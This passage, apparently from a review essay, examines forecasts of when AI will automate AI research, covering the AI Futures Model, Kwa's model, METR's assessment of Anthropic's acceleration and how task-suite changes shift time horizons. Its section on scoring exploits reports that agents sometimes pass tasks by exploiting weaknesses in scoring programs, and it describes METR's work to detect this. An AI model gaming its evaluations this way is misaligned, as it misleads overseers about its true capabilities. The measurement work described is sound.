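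Fixing the bug alone moved Lifland's median nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted further changes, mainly a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve match past horizons much better and the exponential curve match the earliest horizons worse. The group admitted that the good match was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. It also argued that forecasters should not demand too close a match with a single noisy trend. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly finds titotal's standard too strict in several places.

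The group kept its position on superexponential growth, and Lifland now thinks they should have given it a probability above 45%. His main argument is METR's point that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

But the argument doesn't establish when the faster growth begins. The horizon could keep growing exponentially until shortly before such an AI exists, though the group considers this unlikely. Lifland expects the acceleration to become substantial when horizons reach weeks or months, based on his experience with coding projects. He compared how hard various steps seemed to him and got an r of 0.93 from hours to weeks and 0.7 from weeks to years. He chose 0.92 for the next model.

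The group also answered the nanosecond example by tying the doubling time to what AI can do, so anyone who assumes a much shorter horizon should also assume that the next doubling takes much longer. This makes the curve more sensible, but the date still depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. With a present doubling time of 5.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 55 months if r is 0.90, after 69 if it is 0.92, and after 110 if it is 0.95. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably tell these values of r apart.

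### The AI Futures Model

The replacement is the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by software efficiency.

Brendan Halstead explained in a comment on the post that the model uses time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecasters first express METR's time horizon trend as a function of effective compute instead of date. They then extend the trend to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder requires, and use the effective compute at that point as their estimate.

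In this forecast, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, reaching 100% at the level of the Automated Coder. An estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding sets the curve's current value.

Automation feeds back into progress in several steps. As AI takes over some coding tasks, people concentrate on the others. Coding speeds up, but the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold it back, because extra work on one task makes up for very little missing work on another. Extra workers also bring diminishing returns, so four times as much coding labor makes coding only about twice as fast. Faster coding allows more experiments, though these need computing power too. The value of the experiments then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good ones and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the amount of experimentation to get research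 effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows at the rate

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 1, software ten times as efficient would need ten times the research effort to keep improving by the same percentage each year. More efficient software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, which raises R again.

The April 2025 model lacked this brake. If AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. The modelers had not realized they were assuming this. The old time-horizon method, with median parameters and superexponential growth, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031.

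Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about two years of the five-year shift to smaller gains from AI before coding is fully automated. They attribute about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing power that experiments need, and revised parameter estimates. Changes to the model affected their views more than new evidence about AI did, so the shift is a fair indication of how much a forecast can depend on its structure, even when the same people make it from much the same trend.

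After the Automated Coder milestone, the model no longer uses task length directly. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, depends mainly on research taste. In the model, a researcher whose taste is at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of research as the median researcher, and AI's taste improves along this scale as effective compute grows. There was no trend in AI's research taste to extend, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Daniel Kokotajlo expected this stage to take about a year, but he trusts the model less on what happens after coding is automated than on when coding will be automated.

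### How long a horizon does an Automated Coder need?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the required 80% horizon was three years, and Lifland's was about 125 years. The two figures are 5.4 doublings apart, which would take almost two years at a steady four months per doubling.

A commenter on the post called both "complete overkill" for automating enough of the coding that experiments and research taste become the main constraints. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill. The commenter also asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or with less guidance than a person gets.

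The high figures make more sense as readings on METR's scale than as lengths of real projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Such an AI could not replace a company's engineers, so requiring a 50% horizon of years on those tasks would set the bar for automated research too low. The right requirement therefore depends on the test tasks, and people have rarely timed any that take close to a year.

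### One parameter and two decades

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he points out that changing one of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This factor is the r of the superexponential formula, applied here to the effective compute that each doubling needs. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this factor precisely, and his own model, which has eight parameters, does not use it.

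Kokotajlo had found a smaller but still large effect. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth, with everything else unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder in his model by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. A shorter, constant doubling time can therefore offset most of the delay from removing superexponential growth.

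A shorter doubling time was a major reason for the next revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously assumed that the current doubling time was 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used four months and Lifland 4.5, because METR's revised task suite showed faster growth and newly measured models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

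A rough calculation indicates how much each change mattered. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, uses Lifland's r of 0.92, and leaves out any speed-up from AI. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four cuts the time to reach a horizon of three work years from 44 months to 32. Lowering the requirement to one work year as well saves only two or three more months, because the later doublings are short.

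If growth were exponential, the lower requirement would shorten the forecast by more than six months. It is the less well supported of the two changes because it rests on an impression of what one model could do. That model had already affected the forecast through METR's trend, so Kokotajlo in effect counted it twice. This could be justified if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, but there was no measurement of how much more useful it was.

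The AI Futures Project's forecasts kept moving earlier in 2026, and the title of its November 10 post puts an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. By then the group no longer relied on task length alone. In August it had listed two "huge weaknesses" of doing so. The first is that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The group added two other ways to locate the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

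## Can the date be forecast without task length?

Forecasters who doubt that any task length corresponds to automated research can extend a different trend. Some use benchmark scores, while others use the share of research that AI can already do or the speed-up that AI companies get from using it. Their dates range from February 2027 to 2032.

### Forecasts from benchmark scores

A benchmark forecast has two steps. The forecaster extends a general capability score such as the ECI to a future date, then converts that score into an expected result on a particular benchmark. The statistical fit behind the index also supplies the conversion. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* identifies the technique as item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version,

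p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, a sets how sharply results improve, and p is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right. When C equals D, the model gets half of it right.

Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above the best model's score. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data on Anthropic, with a recent trend of about 29 points a year. METR found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. The best model would get half the benchmark right after eight months at the recent rate and after 16 months at the earlier one.

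Epoch AI tested whether a straight line is the right curve to extend. It fitted several curves, including linear and hyperbolic ones, to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch thinks the acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the faster pace lasts, a single line fitted to the whole period would give dates that are too late. Epoch's test doesn't show whether it will last, because a curve can predict held-back results from the same few years and still predict later results badly.

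A bigger difficulty is that no benchmark score counts as automated research. To forecast a date, one has to guess what index score AI will have when it can do research on its own, which is no easier than guessing the task length. The index and time horizon also tend to move together. As dprkay notes, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

Revenue, which the AI Futures Project began using in August, has a different problem: combined growth can speed up just because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) added up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the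 apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share, and that effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

### Kwa's model of the automated share

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )

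S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half of those tasks. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa sets the future growth of L and C in advance.

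In the first equation, AI automates a fraction f of the tasks and L people share the remaining 1 − f, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before. Kwa assumes that AI is never the slow part of the work, and that extra effort on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. The speed-up in labor is therefore 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 0.5 and 100 when f is 0.99. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2.

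Research output rises much less than labor because α is small, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. At f = 0.99, the hundredfold increase in labor multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5, before counting any growth in computing power.

In the second equation, better software increases automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 4.6/v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must grow between a thousandfold and 240-million-fold. In Kwa's model, it was growing 13-fold a year in January 2026, fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from computing power. If that rate stayed constant and f started at 0.5, automation would reach 99% between late 2028 and mid-2033.

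The full model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. It adds the boost from automation, but also assumes that ideas get harder to find and that growth in computing power slows after 2029. The date depends most on v and on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median to 2034. Kwa also made some deliberately conservative choices. In the model, AI never automates all of the work, and it does not develop better research taste as a separate skill.

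Kwa left out task length because of the doubts about it described earlier, and because even rough estimates of how much AI helps researchers could narrow the date more. But he calls his parameter values educated guesses, and he could not test the model on past data because AI had automated so little before 2025. One method he suggests for estimating v uses time horizons, corrected for the difference between test tasks and real ones, so task length may be hard to avoid.

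Later in the year, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

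### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR's list of what it could see, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, Lorica notes.

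AECI, the Anthropic index that METR used, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which would mean that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

METR offers two explanations for getting a lower ratio, 1.4, when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the 1.4 misleading. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

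Most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI seems to come from AI helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

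According to METR, Anthropic said it made its redactions to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

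### From a faster pace to a date

Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's findings into dates. If AI is responsible for 80% of an increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The update places this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

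The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| What the forecasters extend | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by Anthropic staff, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
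| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first method measures AI's research taste against the spread among human researchers. In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). That is roughly the distance from the median researcher to the best one in a thousand. At twice the pace, the same improvement takes six months. The method gives July or September 2027, depending on whether its parameters are fixed or uncertain, but which date goes with which choice is unclear from the group's summary.

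The third method extends a graph Anthropic published, which shows how much of the company's research AI does and how much humans are involved. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, got a similar result from the same data. In his projection, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Recently, each additional ECI point has multiplied AI's contribution to software research by a larger factor than the previous point did. In the fourth method, the forecasters extend the growth of that factor in a straight line, which gives a date of December 2027 if staff accurately report their own uplift. If AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the method gives July.

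To get the February date, the group took simulation runs from its existing model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the median run it kept, AI's research taste had matched that of a median researcher by September. Unlike the simpler methods, these runs also include the extra speed from further automation. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs it had first kept.

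The filtering works only if the model is right and its parameters happened to take unlikely values. If the model's structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November by chance and be wrong about later dates. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the speed-up but reached no strong conclusion. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

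The research-taste method is also sensitive to the assumption that all parts of taste improve equally fast. ronbodkin split taste into two skills: predicting whether a small experiment will work at large scale, and judging whether a better score means a better model. Companies can check the first fairly quickly and train AI on the results, but the second is much harder to check. ronbodkin therefore assumed that the second skill improves by half a standard deviation a year instead of three. This moved the forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task from June 2027 to February 2029. Both the slower rate and the original assumption of equal rates are guesses.

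### Cotra's tenfold uplift

Cotra worked backward from the doubled pace to a labor uplift of four to nine, assuming that labor and experiments matter equally. Cotra then raised the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Kwa's first equation illustrates how large that adjustment can be. It sets software's percentage growth rate equal to research output times S^(−β), where S is software efficiency. If β is 0.5 and faster progress has made S twice what it would otherwise have been, research output has to be 1.4 times as high to keep the same growth rate. Under Cotra's equal weights, that takes twice the labor, so an uplift that started at five would have to reach ten.

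A tenfold uplift speeds up research much more than hiring ten times as many researchers would, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. The tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally. If the uplift keeps growing as models improve, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### How much weight can the 2027 dates bear?

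The staff reports are weak support for Cotra's figure. They came from informal Slack polls in which people picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. AI has improved enormously since then, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In May 2026, METR also criticized a survey in Anthropic's risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

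Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reasons that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The 98% figure fits a rule in which the value of extra people rises with the square root of their number, so one researcher working seven times as fast is worth about 50 at normal speed.

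OpenAI asked its researchers a question like this. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the comparison leaves out part of what AI contributes. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3 but far below seven.

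These estimates imply very different values of f in Kwa's model. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold uplift is equivalent to having 100 times the staff, which corresponds to f = 0.99, the level that Kwa's median forecast reaches in 2032. Giving up 40% of headcount corresponds to f = 0.4. METR found that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important training work on its own, which is hard to reconcile with f = 0.99.

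Something besides AI may have raised the pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not publicly rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If each further doubling added as much, experimental compute would have to be almost four times its trend level to explain half of Anthropic's acceleration. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check, and a company can shift compute to experiments only until it has none left to take from other uses.

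dprkay found that the index scores also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Some of the points share release dates and may be versions of the same underlying model, so there is less independent evidence than the chart suggests. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently. That would lower the average for the year but make the latest trend steeper.

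The several methods that point to 2027 are also not separate confirmations, because most of them use data from Anthropic and more than one uses the same staff reports. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently closed much of the gap in public models, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up should have been harder if AI uplift already decided who leads. The case for 2027 is best supported on the measured acceleration and weakest on the size of the labor uplift.

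### Earlier automation and runaway progress

Even if AI automates research in 2027, progress might not keep accelerating afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence for earlier automation, since AI is better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He considers them only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement in AI to lead to a larger one without extra computing power.

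Davidson considers each step of the feedback loop. In the first, better AI supplies more research labor. He raised his estimate for this step the most, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in labor. In the second, more labor produces more research. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel almost any gain in labor, but the shortage could still become serious later. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects. In the third, more research produces better AI. Davidson raised this estimate only a little, because some of the recent speed-up may have come from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

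Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether the loop would cause runaway acceleration. If it does not, he expects progress to be two to three times as fast once AI research is automated, and he believes the world could not handle that pace.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from shortly before METR's assessment, was similarly inconclusive. In its model, runaway progress requires AI both to keep taking over more research tasks and to keep getting more done with the same computing power on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli estimates a return to research effort for each, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate indefinitely. The estimated return for taking over tasks, derived partly from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to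 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ tenfold. Runaway progress occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

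## How much does the date depend on which tasks are measured?

Tadepalli's simulations and the AI Futures Project's models both use time horizons as one of their inputs. These horizons come from particular suites of test tasks. A different suite would have given the same AI systems different horizons and could also have changed the slope of the trend.

### METR's revision of January 2026

METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and measured some of the same models again, which shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or altered had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. The new tasks came from METR's existing collection and had since passed its quality checks.

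METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. These are six of them, with 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new suite gave the oldest models shorter horizons and the newer models longer ones, so the trend line became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the average doubling time between them fell from 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed.

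Between METR's old task suite and its new one, the estimated doubling time for all models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is just inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval is meant to cover the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. But the two suites share 155 tasks, about two thirds of the new suite, so a shift this large is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

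METR also switched the software that runs the tests, but this explains little of the change. On the old tasks, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. Keeping the new software but changing the tasks then raised it to 119 minutes, an increase of about half. The same change of tasks hardly moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, and thinks they probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. If the added short tasks are unusually hard for AI relative to the time people need for them, and the added long ones are unusually easy, weak models will look weaker and strong models stronger. METR considers the new suite better overall, but the old slope also measured real progress on a different mix of tasks.

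*METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the revision of the task suite as confirmation that AI progress had sped up since 2024. The AI Futures Project also cited the revised suite when it shortened its doubling times that spring, so its forecast changed partly because the tasks had changed.

### What the revision does to a crossing date

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest horizon on both suites. The table extends each trend from that model to a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours.

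| Models used for the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Crossing date, old suite | Crossing date, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | August 2028 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | June 2027 | February 2027 |

Changing the task suite moves the work-month date by up to six months. It moves the work-year date by more than ten months on the trend since 2023, because a work year is more doublings away. How far back the trend starts matters more, moving the work-month date by over a year on either suite.

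The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes growth look slower before GPT-4 and faster after it, and these effects roughly cancel over the whole period.

The human times for most of the long tasks are also estimates. METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it has measured human times for only five of them, down from six. If the estimates were twice the true times, and this doubled Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon but didn't affect GPT-4's, the true horizon would have doubled 5.5 times between the two models instead of 6.5. The average doubling time would then be almost six months instead of five. The estimates could equally be too short, which would make true growth faster than measured.

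### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A doubling can also mean different things at different points on the same suite, as the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows. Nguyen and Fithian found that stretch by fitting a more flexible formula than METR's:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The constant b and the function f are the same for every model. Nguyen and Fithian made f a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which can bend but never decreases. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's curve with the same steepness for every model.

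Alexander Barry had already tried splines in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), but they did no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate spline to each model. With a single shared curve, all 26 models provide evidence about how hard a four-minute or four-hour task is.

In a second version, each task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests, and related tasks share part of that difference. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures.

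Swapping tasks can move a horizon so much because a model's success depends in large part on something about the particular task that its length doesn't capture. In the data, when a model attempts the same task several times, all the attempts have the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for each task.

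The flat stretch mostly affects the record of past progress. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside its 95% intervals. All the methods nearly agree on the strongest models.

The shape of f beyond the existing tasks matters more for a forecast. If AI's ability rises at a steady rate, the horizon's doubling time is proportional to the steepness of f. At today's steepness, the horizon takes seven months to grow from 40 hours to a work month. It would take 15 months if f were twice as steep beyond 40 hours, and less than four if f were half as steep.

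The longest tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same roughly straight-line relationship, and they warn that checking a straight-line fit will not reveal a bend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that nobody knows how hard METR-style tasks lasting weeks or months would be, and that people might not complete half of them. If so, an AI with a month-long 50% horizon would already be better than people at such tasks, and a forecaster who waits for that horizon would be using too high a threshold.

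### Capability has no natural unit

A more general objection to all these trends is that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to about 12, was bigger than all earlier progress combined. The same step was only 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The data cannot show which measure gives the true size of the step.

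The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same problem. The distance between two models on the index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert benchmark results into scores. A differently shaped curve might fit the results about as well but space the models differently. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in AI. The ECI and METR's time horizon both started rising faster around 2024, and they could agree partly because their tests changed in similar ways.

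The best reply is that forecasting a crossing date doesn't require a natural unit. Whether an AI agent completes half of the 40-hour tasks in a suite depends on the agent and the suite, not on how anyone draws the axis. A forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress has been regular and some reason to expect that to continue.

Nguyen and Fithian provide some evidence of that regularity. Their ability scores, the a in the formula, don't assume that every doubling is equally hard, yet after a simple rescaling they match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The steady trend therefore doesn't depend on that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may in effect be measuring this ability, in which case the number would be useful but expressing it in hours would be misleading. The match is not independent confirmation, because both methods use the same tasks and a similar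 S-curve.

The objection weakens claims about how fast AI is improving more than it weakens forecasts of when AI will complete tasks of a given length. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are growing about twice as fast as before assumes that an index point always represents the same amount of improvement. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by a certain date doesn't need that assumption. However, this is true only when the threshold is a task length, and almost none of the thresholds for automated research are.

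### Saturation and scoring exploits

The January revision was partly an attempt to keep the task suite hard enough for new models. It doubled the number of long tasks, which made the longest horizon estimates more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. By March, Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost all of it. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, its estimated horizon depends on those failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. If an agent passed every task, its results would be consistent with any horizon longer than the longest task.

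Regularization is a penalty that statisticians often add to keep fitted values from becoming extreme, and it has more influence when there is less evidence. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization that had affected its measurements. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Forecasters therefore had no dependable METR horizon for models above 16 hours until the November update, and a sudden acceleration would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

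Agents can also pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a weakness in the program that scores it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine these runs and correct the scores where necessary.

Exploits that the reviewers miss can substantially inflate the estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in that rate produces a large error in the horizon. If undetected exploits raised its success rate from 50% to 55% at its true horizon, the estimate would be about 40% too long. At the current doubling time, that would bring a crossing date forward by just under two months. Broken tasks that no agent can pass have the opposite effect.

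The slope is wrong only if the proportion of missed exploits changes. If newer models exploit scoring more often, or in ways that are harder to notice, the measured doubling time will be too short.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

In March, Cotra doubted that METR could create new software tasks that were hard enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026 and still came from a similar distribution. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that can measure more capable models, as well as tests of judgment on which models did worse than people. Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, so the distribution has probably shifted again.

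Newsroom America describes the human completion times for the much longer tasks as estimates. Measuring them directly would be very expensive, because METR has typically had about four people attempt each task it times. For a task lasting one work month, that would take about four months of paid work, and METR would get a usable time only from the people who succeeded.

Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months for the update, or about 110 days. This falls between the January suite's doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growth was therefore still rapid after another substantial change in the tasks, which is moderate evidence that rapid growth isn't peculiar to one suite, although METR chose the tasks in both.

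A rough check gives a similar rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours a year later. That is 2.9 doublings in at most twelve months, or one about every four months. But the two figures come from different task suites. If switching to the November tasks raised measured horizons as much as the January revision raised GPT-5's, the switch would account for 0.6 of those doublings, and the true average doubling time would be more than five months. To avoid this problem, METR has to run older models on the new tasks too.

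The choice between these slopes has little effect on the forecast date for a nearby threshold. Using the January suite's 131-day doubling time instead of the November rate would make the forecast date about six weeks later for a work-month horizon and about four months later for a work-year horizon.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

When METR measured horizons in domains outside its own suite, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

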